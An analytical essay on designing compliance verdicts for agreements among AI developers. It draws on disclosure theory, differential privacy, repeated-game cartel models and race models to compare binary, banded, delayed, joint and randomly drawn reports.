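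Verdicts between AI developers can easily violate the second assumption, because the leak is a cost of disclosure. Suppose going to the intermediary hurts a developer as much as two extra safety problems would. The developers with zero, one and two problems still disclose, but the developer with three has nothing to gain, since the silent developers now average five. Silence could then mean anywhere from three to seven problems. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* lists Verrecchia's 1983 work on costly disclosure and discusses how competition in product markets creates such costs. A developer with valuable secrets therefore has an innocent reason to stay silent, although a rival may take its silence as a sign that it has such secrets.

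The first assumption fails if a silent developer might not have a verdict. Dye in 1985, and Jung and Kwon in 1988, studied this case. Suppose there is a 40% chance that nobody has inspected a developer yet, and 80% of inspected developers pass and say so. The probability that a silent developer has failed is then only 23%. A fixed public calendar rules out the innocent explanation for silence, because everyone knows that the January inspection took place. The calendar is the best defence for a developer's training dates, but it also makes the developer's silence more damaging. This helps the agreement, because a developer that failed can't conceal the result by staying silent.

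Unravelling also requires everyone to agree on what counts as good news. In *Silence is Safest*, Bond and Zeng (2018) explain why a company may say nothing when it doesn't know what its audience wants. A strong model pleases investors and alarms regulators, while a weak one does the opposite, so a cautious developer may prefer that neither group finds out. According to Bond and Zeng, such companies disclose even less if any disclosure must be fully public. A company that would refuse to take part if the report were public might therefore agree if it went only to the other developers. But private reporting helps only with facts that audiences judge differently, such as capability levels, and not with a broken safety commitment, which hardly anyone would see as good news.

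Audiences can also be too trusting. In a laboratory game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information, as the theory predicts. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence, at least when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. Rival AI developers would probably be harder to fool than these players, because they have analysts, a lot of money at stake and years of experience with each other.

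### Noise and differential privacy

Calendars and common test lists don't reduce the information in the verdicts themselves, but the intermediary can reduce it by making its answers slightly random. Differential privacy is the standard way to measure how much protection this gives. Computer scientists developed it for publishing statistics about a group of people without exposing anyone in the group.

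The definition compares two databases D and D′ that differ in at most one person's record. As Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, state it, a randomised procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

If ε is small, one person's record barely changes the chance of any output. Dwork and colleagues think of ε as 0.01 or 0.1, or in some cases ln 2 or ln 3.

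For a compliance check, let D be a developer under the ceiling and D′ the same developer over it. An intermediary that is wrong 10% of the time reports a pass nine times as often for D as for D′, so ε is ln 9, or about 2.2. Lowering ε to ln 3, or about 1.1, would require an error rate of 25%. Lowering it to 0.1 would require an error rate of 47.5%, which is barely better than tossing a coin.

Differential privacy is therefore the wrong tool for hiding whether one developer complied. It is designed to publish facts about many people while hiding each of them, but a verdict is a fact about a single company. It can still hide details finer than the verdict, such as the developer's exact score, as well as one company's contribution to an industry-wide total.

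Repetition weakens the protection. If one answer has a privacy loss of ε₁ and another has ε₂, the two together have a loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. Suppose the intermediary gives twelve monthly verdicts on a developer whose compliance never changes, and each is wrong 25% of the time, independently of the others. A rival who goes by the more common answer will be right about 95% of the time. The intermediary could instead choose its random error once and repeat the same answer until the developer's compliance changes, but then a compliant developer might get a false fail every month for a year. *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (Kaplan, Mansour and Stemmer, 2020) explains that under a looser definition, which allows a tiny chance that the guarantee fails, the privacy loss from k answers grows only with roughly the square root of k.

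Dwork and colleagues looked for a better way to protect statistics that are published continually. Their example was a website where people report flu symptoms, which had to keep a running count of cases while hiding whether a case arrived in any particular period. Adding fresh noise to each new total works badly because a case in the first week affects every later total, so the privacy losses add up. The researchers instead divided the whole time span into halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and gave each segment its own random number. Each published total includes the random numbers for all the segments that contain the current period.

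With 1,024 periods, every total includes ten of these random numbers. One extra case affects up to 1,024 totals, but slightly different values for about ten of the random numbers are enough to disguise it. The error in this method grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of periods, and Dwork and colleagues proved that no private method can avoid some logarithmic growth. Chan, Shi and Song (2010) built a counter with similar properties in *Private and Continual Release of Statistics*. AI developers could use such a counter to publish a running total of safety incidents across the industry without revealing in which week any one incident happened. With only six companies and a handful of incidents, though, the noise might be larger than the count.

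Dwork and colleagues also noticed that an answer leaks information by staying the same. Suppose an intermediary uses noisy checks, which a developer just below the ceiling passes 80% of the time and a developer far below it passes 99% of the time. A rival that first thinks the two equally likely will be 93% sure after twelve passes in a row that the developer is far below, even though any single pass reveals little. Dwork and colleagues solved this by adding noise to the threshold as well as to the measurement.

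The sparse vector technique uses the same idea and suits a long series of checks that a developer expects to pass. In the version that Kaplan and colleagues describe, the intermediary would work as follows:

1. Add random noise to the ceiling once, and keep the result secret.
2. At each check, add fresh noise to the developer's score and compare it with the noisy ceiling.
3. Report a pass if the score is below the noisy ceiling. Otherwise report a fail and stop.

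The privacy loss for the whole series is a single ε, however many passes it contains. Roth (2011) explains in the lecture notes *The Sparse Vector Technique* that with ordinary noise, the loss grows with the number of questions. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) contains a computer-checked proof of the guarantee for a version in which the questions don't depend on earlier answers. To continue after a fail, the intermediary has to restart with new noise, which adds to the privacy loss, so the agreement needs a cap on the number of fails.

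The ceiling can change between questions. *On Differentially Private Mechanisms for Linear Regression* (2026) describes a setting in which each question has its own threshold, possibly chosen after the earlier answers, and the number of above-threshold answers is capped. The cap would hinder a rival that tries to find a developer's score by repeatedly halving the range, because about half of its questions would end in a fail and it would soon reach the cap. A patient rival could instead lower the ceiling one point at a time until the first fail, which would still bring it close to the developer's score. Only the noise would keep it from learning the exact figure. *Make Up Your Mind* (2016) extends the technique to answers with three values (below, between or above two thresholds), which would allow a simple graded report.

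All of this protection makes some verdicts false. If the intermediary wants to hide differences of one point on the 100-point test, with ε at 1 for the whole series, the technique adds noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 points to the ceiling and 5.7 points to each score. A developer whose true score is ten points below the ceiling then has about a 5% chance of wrongly failing any given check, and a 42% chance of at least one false fail over twelve monthly checks. A developer ten points above the ceiling has about a 5% chance of wrongly passing any given check.

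A developer can reduce this risk by staying further below the limit. At twenty points below, the chance of a false fail during the year drops to about 5%. The noise therefore makes the ceiling stricter in practice than the number in the agreement. It also means that rivals who see a fail cannot be sure the developer broke the agreement, and so have a harder time deciding whether to keep complying themselves.

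The developer gets limited secrecy in return, because the guarantee weakens as the gap between scores grows. When two scores are ten points apart, the guarantee allows some series of verdicts to be up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely under one score as under the other. Rivals will struggle to tell a score of 70 from 71, but this much noise will not stop them from telling 70 from 40 if the ceiling lies between them.

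## Theory: how much rivals must see to keep cooperating

Most ways of reducing a leak make verdicts later, coarser or less reliable. But verdicts also have to deter developers from breaking their promises, which limits how late, coarse or unreliable the verdicts can be. The limit depends on why a selfish developer would keep a promise.

### Retaliation and patience

Economists usually study this question with a game called the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers have promised each other to limit their training runs, and each month, each developer either complies or secretly defects. If both comply, each earns 2. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. If both defect, each earns 1. In a single month, a developer earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and earn 1 when they could have earned 2.

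Repetition can change this, because a developer that defects today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. Suppose each complies until it learns of a defection, and then defects for good. A developer that defects now gains one extra unit this month and loses one unit in every later month. It will refuse that trade only if it is patient enough. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures patience as how much a developer values next month's earnings relative to this month's.

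The threat only works if the agreement has no known end date. If both developers know that it expires in December, neither has anything to lose by defecting in December. Each expects the other to defect then, so neither has a reason to cooperate in November either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

### What a late report costs

Let c be what a developer earns each month while everyone cooperates, b what a defector earns while the others still comply, and p what everyone earns once cooperation has collapsed. Suppose rivals react D months after the defection begins. Cooperating forever is worth c/(1−δ). Defecting brings b for D months and p from then on, which is worth

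[b(1 − δ^D) + pδ^D] / (1 − δ)

Cooperation holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

δ^D ≥ (b − c) / (b − p)

With b = 3, c = 2 and p = 1, the right-hand side is one half. The table shows the smallest monthly discount factor that sustains cooperation with these payoffs and with two larger rewards for defecting.

| Months until rivals react | b = 3 | b = 5 | b = 11 |
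|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Whether a company's discount factor reaches 0.94 a month depends on how much it discounts future profits and on the chance that the game ends, for example because a government takes over or a company drops out. If there is no chance of the game ending, a company that discounts future profits at 10% a year has a monthly factor of about 0.992, and with b = 3 it would keep cooperating even if its rivals took seven years to react. If the chance is 5% a month, the same company tolerates a delay of only 11 months, and at 10% a month it tolerates six.

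D is the total time from a defection to the rivals' response, including the delay in publishing a verdict. Suppose a developer defects just after a quarterly inspection. The next inspection is three months away and takes a month, the agreement delays the verdict by another six months, and rivals need two more months to restart their own training. D is then 12 months, twice the official delay.

### Winning before the report arrives

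The formula assumes that a defector earns only p once its rivals react. But a secret training run might produce a lead that rivals cannot undo. If the defector then earns w a month forever, and w is at least as large as c, defecting is more profitable than cooperating at every discount factor. Greater patience increases the incentive to defect, because a patient developer puts more weight on the permanent earnings.

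The time rivals have to respond is therefore as important as their patience. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier AI development and worry that the other will advance in secret. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, with computing power doubling every six months in the example, so the later a country breaks out, the less time it needs to reach the frozen frontier, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed. A follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader if it breaks out at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it breaks out two years later.

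The shorter this window, the more monitoring the countries need to deter a breakout, and eventually the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to them. In Gan's example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the window falls below 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Gan presents the payoffs behind these figures as illustrative, so the exact months mean little.

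But the direction of the effect matters for delayed reports. Gan subtracts the time a government needs to act from the time it has, and any delay in the verdict would presumably have to be subtracted too. A six-month delay would cut the initial window from 12 months to six, which is too short. Even a delay that is harmless when the developers sign could become dangerous a year later.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the stronger firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. This risk gives them a reason to slow down, or pace themselves, even if nobody retaliates. In an equilibrium, neither firm gains by changing course alone. Racing is the only equilibrium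 when the risk is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and both are possible in between. But if a firm's capabilities stay hidden for a while before deployment, the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that transparency about internal capabilities is important. A compliance verdict could provide some of it by revealing a breach before the AI model reaches the market. But this might not be enough in Fudenberg and Koh's theoretical model, because the leading firm sometimes pauses until its rival catches up. The leader would need to know when that has happened, and a verdict that the rival stayed under a fixed ceiling doesn't reveal it.

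### False alarms

In the models so far, rivals always learn the truth eventually. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose members can't see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls when someone overproduces or when demand is weak. The members agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all produce at normal competitive levels for a fixed time and then go back to restricting output.

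In this equilibrium nobody ever cheats, and everyone knows it. A low price always reflects weak demand, yet the members still carry out the punishment. If they stopped punishing low prices, members could safely overproduce and the cartel would collapse.

AI developers would face the same problem with an intermediary that makes mistakes. Suppose it issues one verdict a month on whether everyone complied, and is wrong 10% of the time. The payoffs are again 3, 2 and 1, and the monthly discount factor is 0.99. If a single fail verdict ends the agreement for good, it lasts ten months on average, and the developers get only 9% of the benefit that error-free cooperation would bring. If they suspend the agreement for two months after each fail verdict, they keep 84% of the benefit, and still no developer gains by defecting.

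Adding noise to the verdict to protect secrets makes this much worse. If the verdict is wrong 25% of the time, each suspension has to last five months and the developers keep only 45% of the benefit. If it is wrong a third of the time, no length of suspension deters defection, however patient the developers are.

Green and Porter list four conditions for their theory, and AI development meets only some of them. Information about compliance would be imperfect, as the theory requires. But the theory also assumes that the industry is stable over time, which this one is not, and that firms know each other's costs. Finally, it assumes that one firm can't be punished without punishing the others. A verdict on a named developer would make it possible to punish only that developer, for example through a fine paid to those that complied, and a false alarm would then waste less. Suspending the limits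 may also do lasting damage, because developers that train without them for two months keep the stronger models, whereas a cartel can return to its old prices after a price war.

If errors do so much harm, more precise verdicts should help. Kandori (1992) proved a version of this in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*. When a public signal about the players' behaviour becomes more informative, they can still sustain every outcome they could before, and may be able to sustain new ones. For example, a test score is more informative than a pass or fail. Players who receive the score can agree to react only to whether it is above the ceiling, so the extra detail can't hurt them.

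This supports publishing scores only if the players base their actions solely on public information about past behaviour. But a rival can also learn from the score how strong the developer is now, which may change what the rival gains by defecting. Developers can agree to ignore a score when deciding whether to retaliate, but they can't stop a rival from using it to plan a secret training run.

### Releasing several verdicts together

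Holding information back can even reduce the damage from false alarms. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, point out that under perfect monitoring, faster reporting has the same effect as more patient players, which is the result in the table of delays. Under imperfect monitoring, the effects differ, and releasing several periods' signals together can make cooperation more efficient.

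For example, suppose the intermediary that is wrong 10% of the time keeps each monthly verdict sealed and releases them two at a time. The developers suspend the agreement only if both verdicts are fails. If everyone complies, the chance of suspension is 1%. A developer that defects in one of the two months raises it to 9%. Under monthly reporting, a defection raised the chance from 10% to 90%. Both increases are ninefold, but with bundled verdicts the threat of suspension deters defection in both months, so the developers bear the expected loss from one threat instead of two.

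Because the punishment is now less likely, it has to be harsher. With a discount factor of 0.99, the suspension must last 15 months instead of two. But the developers keep 94% of the benefit of cooperation, up from 84%, because a false alarm happens only about once in a hundred bundles.

The scheme works only if the monthly verdicts stay sealed until the bundle is released. If a developer learns early that the first month's verdict was a pass, it knows the bundle can't contain two fails, so it can defect in the second month without risk. Publishing the verdicts monthly and agreeing to react only every second month therefore wouldn't work, because the developers would use the early result to choose when to defect. Kandori's reasoning about ignoring extra detail doesn't cover this case.

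The number of verdicts the intermediary can usefully bundle is also limited. If a bundle covers three months and only three fails trigger a suspension, defecting for one month raises the chance of punishment from 0.1% to 0.9%. That increase is too small to deter a developer with a discount factor of 0.99, even if the punishment is ending the agreement permanently. A lower threshold, such as two fails out of three, would make punishment more likely but also cause more false alarms.

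Bundling also helps AI developers keep secrets, because a quarterly statement reveals less about training dates than an immediate one. But it gives a defector more time before anyone reacts. The 15-month suspension is also hard to imagine in the AI industry, since companies might spend it racing to build the systems they had agreed to delay. Bundling seems best suited to commitments where a breach of a few months does limited harm, such as a minimum share of computing power for safety research.

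### When more information helps the defector

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, wanted to explain why several European cartels had kept their members' sales figures private, when economists generally believed that transparency helped cartels. They separate three effects of giving firms more information:

- Monitoring: firms can detect cheating more easily.
- Coordination: the cartel can adapt its prices to market conditions.
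- Deviations: a firm that wants to cheat can choose a better time, place and price for it.

Better monitoring and coordination help a cartel, but it suffers if its members can also pick better times to cheat. The same tradeoff applies to AI developers. Suppose a secret training run is worth either 5 or 1, with equal probability each month, depending on how far ahead the rival is. All other payoffs are as before, and rivals detect any defection after one month. A developer that doesn't know the rival's position expects 3 from defecting, so a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to deter it. If a report reveals the position, the developer can wait for a month when defecting is worth 5. Deterring it then takes a discount factor of at least 0.75, so cooperation is harder to sustain even though detection is no better.

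Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a general result of this kind for cartels that divide up the market. Each firm has a cost advantage in its home market and promises to stay out of the other firms' home markets. Firms keep this promise only if their discount factor, the weight they place on future profits, is high enough. More precise information about competitors' prices and sales never lowers the minimum discount factor required, and under further technical conditions always raises it.

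The proof works by switching off the two helpful effects, which requires strong assumptions. Some fit AI developers better than others:

| Assumption | Does it hold for AI developers? |
|---|---|
| A firm always notices when another enters its home market, or the other can prove that it stayed out | Only if verdicts are reliable, because a secret training run takes no customers from anyone while it lasts |
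| A signal about one firm's price reveals nothing directly about another's | Roughly, if inspections are separate, but not if a shared inspection team's delays show who is keeping it busy |
| Each market's conditions depend only on that market's own past, so a firm needs no news from elsewhere to price well at home | Doubtful, because ideas spread between developers |
| Every firm knows the others' costs and can punish a cheat as harshly as possible | No, but Sugaya and Wolitzky obtain a similar result for firms whose costs are completely hidden |

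The assumption that entry is noticed matters most, because it limits the theorem to what developers should reveal beyond a reliable verdict. If the intermediary catches every breach, a pass proves that the developer "stayed out", and also publishing the score can only help a rival plan a defection. But if the intermediary misses many breaches, the theorem no longer applies, and the score might help catch them.

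In Gan's calibration, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that diffuses from the leader, so the follower's prospects depend heavily on the leader's position. How much a developer needs to know about its rivals' progress depends on its commitment. It can obey a fixed ceiling without knowing anything about them, but it can't keep a promise to stay level with them unless it knows how far along they are.

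Sugaya and Wolitzky also give an example where better information helps firms detect cheating but also helps them target their own. Cooperation requires the same patience with full information as with none, and less patience anywhere in between. The best amount of information is smaller if demand tends to stay the same from one period to the next, because information about the past is then a better guide to the present. By the same reasoning, AI developers should guard their research directions more closely than their capability levels, because capability levels change faster.

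An intermediary can also reveal less when defection is more tempting. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies firms that sell identical products and rely on an intermediary, such as a pricing algorithm, for information about demand. A firm gains most from undercutting the others when demand is high. The intermediary maximises the firms' profits by revealing the exact level of demand when it is below some cutoff, and otherwise revealing only that it is above the cutoff.

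Suppose that in any month a secret run is worth 1, 3 or 5 to an AI developer, with equal chances, and the discount factor is 0.7. A developer that knows the value is 5 will defect. The intermediary can safely reveal when the value is 1. If it reports only "3 or 5" in the other months, the developer expects a value of 4 on average and keeps complying. A graded report designed this way could reveal quite a lot without encouraging defection, but the intermediary would have to know what tempts each developer.

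This result depends on the details of the market. In a version with differentiated products and linear demand, Sugaya and Wolitzky find that the intermediary should reveal everything. AI models are also differentiated, so the case for withholding information can't rest on the basic version alone. In MIT News' *Study offers new view of how cartels work*, Wolitzky says it would be nice to have a thorough account of when more information makes collusion easier or harder.

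### What race models add

In models of repeated cooperation, a leak is a problem because it might break an agreement. Race models describe how rivals with no agreement act on knowledge of each other's position. In the best-known one, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

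A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The model also includes enmity, which is 1 if a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster and 0 if it doesn't mind who wins. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
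| Only their own capability | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 23% |

If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners. A weak team wins only if the other is weak too, which is rare when μ is high. If teams know everyone's capability, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often. Armstrong and colleagues call this the "curse of too much information". But they also found that when enmity and μ are both 0.5, disaster is less likely if capabilities are public (67%) than if each team knows only its own (78%).

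In this model the team with the highest score always wins, which makes small advantages extremely valuable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, with a parameter m that sets how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m = 1 and a 65% chance when m = 6. In its model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive, which in the main numerical example means m above 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer because rivals who learn they are far apart compete less.

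Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War history. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States saw that it was behind in a close race and sped up its own satellite programme. The Americans had to guess where they stood on long-range missiles. They wrongly believed that they were far behind and built up quickly. By 1961, when they learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These cases show how the mechanisms might work, but they are weak evidence that the model is right because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

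Whether a verdict makes a race more dangerous depends on what it reveals about the distance between rivals. Suppose a developer at level 3 thinks its competitor is equally likely to be at any of eight levels. The chance that they are within one level of each other is then 38%. If the competitor passes a check with a ceiling of 3, that chance rises to 67%, and in a decisive race both may start to cut corners. If the competitor fails, the chance drops to 20%, and the developer learns that it is behind. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that is far enough behind has no reason to take more risks. People may not behave that way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that lagging participants were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

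## Binary, graded and delayed reports compared in one worked example

In this example, an intermediary inspects the earlier developer every quarter. The developer's ceiling is level 6, and a rival thinks the developer is equally likely to be at any of the eight levels. The payoffs per quarter are now 3 for defecting alone, 2 if everyone complies and 1 once cooperation has collapsed, the same values as before. The intermediary makes no mistakes at first.

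### How much detail to give

A pass or fail leaks 0.81 bits on average, as before. If the intermediary instead reports one of three bands (levels 1–3, 4–6 or 7–8), the average leak is

2 × 3/8 × log₂(8/3) + 2/8 × log₂(8/2) = 1.06 + 0.50 = 1.56 bits

Reporting the exact level removes all 3 bits of the rival's uncertainty. A banded report reveals no more about a fail than the binary report does, so the extra 0.75 bits it leaks are all about developers that kept their promise.

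In return, rivals get some warning before a breach. Suppose the developer's level rises by one with probability one half each quarter, and otherwise stays the same. The chance of a breach in the next quarter is 1 in 12 after a bare pass, 1 in 6 after a report of "4–6", and 1 in 2 after an exact report of level 6. A report of "1–3" rules out a breach for three quarters.

A more detailed report can make a rival less likely to defect. The rival in the earlier example has a secret training run that succeeds only if the developer is at level 4 or below, and it defects if the chance of success is above 60%. With no report the chance is 50%, so it complies. A bare pass, which occurs 75% of the time, raises the chance to 67%, so the rival defects. With bands, it defects only after a report of "1–3", which occurs 37.5% of the time, because "4–6" lowers its chance of success to 33%. The rival still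 gains more from the bands on average, because when it defects it is certain to succeed.

### The same verdict a year later

Now suppose the intermediary publishes each pass or fail four quarters late. The developer may have moved up as many as four levels since the inspection, so the scale has to extend to level 12.

The leak about the current level is the uncertainty in the old verdict (0.81 bits) minus whatever would remain if the rival knew the current level. A developer now at level 6 or below must have passed a year ago, and one at level 11 or 12 must have failed. Only the levels in between leave any doubt:

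| Current level | Chance of this level | Chance that the old verdict was a fail | Remaining uncertainty in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12.5% | 6% | 0.34 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 31% | 0.90 |
| 9 | 11.7% | 67% | 0.92 |
| 10 | 8.6% | 91% | 0.44 |

The remaining uncertainty averages 0.30 bits when weighted by the chance of each level, so the late verdict leaks 0.81 − 0.30 = 0.51 bits. It is also much less reassuring. After a year-old pass, the rival still sees a 33% chance that the developer is now over the ceiling, down from 50% before the report.

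The delay makes cooperation harder to sustain because rivals react five quarters after a defection instead of one. With these payoffs, cooperation now requires δ⁵ ≥ 1/2, so the minimum quarterly discount factor rises from 0.50 to 0.87. The earlier company that sees a 5% chance each month of the game ending has a quarterly factor of about 0.84, which is below the new minimum.

This assumes that everyone waits equally long. Kinateder (2009), in *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*, analyzes a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which two players see each other's moves one period late, but the third sees both players' moves immediately. The required discount factor rises only from 0.33 to 0.414. It never exceeds 0.5, however long the delay, as long as at least one other player sees each player's moves immediately. That player retaliates straight away, which cuts the cheater's payoff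 from 4 to 2 before the rest find out. If everyone had to wait five periods, the same payoffs would require a discount factor of 0.80.

### One verdict for four developers

An intermediary could also inspect four developers and announce only "all comply" or "not all comply". If each developer passes independently with probability 0.75, all four pass with probability 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32. The joint verdict then leaks 0.90 bits about the four developers, compared with 4 × 0.81 ≈ 3.25 bits for separate verdicts.

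A joint verdict leaks less than four separate ones only when a developer fails. If the verdict is "all comply", everyone learns that each developer is at level 6 or below, as they would from four separate passes. If it is "not all comply", outsiders don't learn which developers failed, and their estimate of the probability that any particular developer failed rises from 25% to 37%.

A signatory that knows it complied can infer more, because the verdict then depends only on the other three, who all pass with probability 0.42. It learns 0.98 bits about them, and after "not all comply" it puts the chance that each of them failed at 43%. A signatory that broke its own promise learns nothing about the others, because it already knew the verdict would be "not all comply".

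The protection depends on the size of the group. With only two developers, one that complied can deduce the other's result. *Information exchange in cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) recounts that Japan's competition authority had the same concern about sales data and refused to let the only two firms in the titanium sponge industry exchange even aggregate figures. In a larger group, developers that complied could share their results and identify the violator by elimination, if they could trust each other's word.

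*Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* proposes blurring such results with "virtual inputs". Here, that could mean adding an imaginary fifth developer that fails at random 10% of the time. This would be a poor trade, because a complying signatory's suspicion of each of the others after "not all comply" would fall only from 43% to 40%, and there would be a false alarm in one quarter out of ten even if everyone complied.

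The joint verdict can still deter defection. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) gives an example in which one public bit, showing whether everybody cooperated, sustains cooperation in a group of any size. Players don't need to be more patient in larger groups, because any single defection changes the bit.

Accidents undermine this result. Suppose each complying developer has a 5% chance every quarter of failing by accident. A group of four will then get a false "not all comply" report in 19% of quarters, and a group of six, the number that signed the White House accord, in 26%. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that with independent accidents and a fixed discount factor, the number of bits needed to sustain cooperation grows in proportion to the number of players. This holds even if only an intermediary sees the information and privately tells each player what to do. These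 bits describe what players did, so the theorem doesn't require anyone to reveal capabilities unless the promise is about capabilities.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also show that punishing everyone together works in large groups only if the members' patience grows exponentially with the size of the group. Four or six developers are too few for the theorem to rule out joint verdicts, but false alarms are already frequent at that size.

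A numerical total can be more forgiving than an all-or-nothing verdict. Awaya and Krishna find that a cartel can collude almost perfectly when a third party publishes only its members' total sales. Each firm's sales vary a lot, but the total is steadier, so a secret price cut shows up in it. Developers' total use of computing power might similarly reveal a large secret training run, but only if their ordinary use is fairly steady.

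Another option is to draw one of the four developers at random each quarter and publish only its verdict, by name. This leaks 0.81 bits about the group, slightly less than the joint verdict. A defector gains 1 immediately and has a one in four chance of losing 1 in every later quarter, so it complies if

1 ≤ 1/4 × δ/(1 − δ)

This requires a discount factor of at least 0.80. Publishing all four verdicts a year late would leak 2.05 bits and require a discount factor of at least 0.87, so random draws leak less and deter better. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that random auditing in a large group comes close to the best that any scheme with the same amount of information can achieve. But a continuing breach has a 24% chance of escaping the draw for more than five quarters, by which time the late verdict would have exposed it.

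### Errors and gaming

So far the intermediary has read every level correctly. Suppose instead that its test reads one level too high 10% of the time and one level too low 10% of the time, except where that would run off the scale. After a binary fail, there is a 5% chance that the developer actually complied. If the intermediary publishes the exact reading, rivals can tell that a developer with a reading of 7 has a 10% chance of having complied, while one with a reading of 8 has none. They could ask for a second test after a 7 and retaliate at once after an 8. The three bands don't allow this because they put both readings in the same band.

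A cutoff also gives developers a target. *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* (2023) studies how people change their characteristics to get selected, for example by an exam with a pass mark. A simple pass mark concentrates effort among those just short of it. Under a capability ceiling, a developer at level 7 has the most to gain, and could hold its model back or train it to do badly on the test. If developers can make a model look one level weaker, a binary report gives only those at level 7 a reason to do so. Bands also give a developer at level 4 a reason to pose as level 3 if a low band means less scrutiny, and exact reports let any developer above level 1 mislead its rivals. But under all three kinds of report, only a developer at level 7 can turn a fail into a pass.

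Making the result less predictable may help. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) examines ratings of people who can make their performance look better than it is, and identifies when an uncertain rating is best. An intermediary could vary its tests so that developers don't know exactly what to prepare for, though this would make some verdicts less accurate.

### The forms side by side

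The table gives each form's leak about all four developers together. The discount factors assume error-free verdicts.

| Form of report | Leak in bits | Warning before a breach | Discount factor required | If the intermediary errs | Room for gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, immediate | 3.25 | None | 0.50 | Rivals can't tell a narrow fail from a clear one | Level 7 poses as 6 |
| Three bands, immediate | 6.25 | A low band rules out a breach for three quarters | 0.50 | As for binary | Level 4 may also pose as 3 |
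| Exact level, immediate | 12 | Shows how soon a breach could happen | 0.50 | Rivals can ask for a retest after a 7 | Any developer above level 1 can look weaker |
| Binary, four quarters late | 2.05 | None | 0.87 | Time to correct the error before publication | A defector has an extra year before exposure |
| Joint verdict, immediate | 0.90 | None | 0.50 | One false fail affects all four | The violator stays anonymous |
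| One developer at random, immediate | 0.81 | None | 0.80 | Only the developer drawn is affected | Little, if nobody knows in advance who is next |

An immediate binary verdict on each named developer seems the best starting point for a capability ceiling. It deters defection as well as reporting the exact level does, and leaks about one-fourth as much information. If developers won't accept even that much leakage, random draws look better than a long delay, unless a breach could give the defector a permanent lead within a few quarters.

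### Combining reports

An intermediary could publish a binary verdict immediately and the details a year later. The required discount factor would stay at 0.50, because rivals could respond to the immediate verdict.

How much secrecy this preserves depends on the details. The rival from the delay example, which has seen no earlier reports, now thinks the developer could be anywhere from level 1 to level 12, with a 50% chance of being over the ceiling.

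| What the intermediary publishes | Leak about the current level, in bits |
|---|---|
| Current pass or fail only | 1.00 |
| Current pass or fail, plus the band from a year ago | 1.36 |
| Current band (1–3, 4–6, or 7 and above) | 1.42 |
| Current pass or fail, plus the exact level from a year ago | 1.59 |
| Current exact level | 3.31 |

Delaying a report of the exact level halves the leak, but delaying a report of the band hardly reduces it. The bands are three levels wide and the developer moves up by only two levels a year on average, so an old band is still a good guide to the current level.

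The US Federal Reserve uses a similar combination for its discount window, through which it lends to banks. It publishes weekly totals quickly and, according to its *Discount Window Lending*, the details of each loan about two years later. Huther and Gohel (2025) analysed the details for the first three quarters of 2023, when several American banks failed. They found that, excluding First Republic Bank, most of the borrowing was a normal mix of real need and routine testing, which was harder to see from the weekly totals. Delayed details could likewise show that an AI developer's failure to comply was narrow or brief, but they would come too late to stop rivals from overreacting to it.

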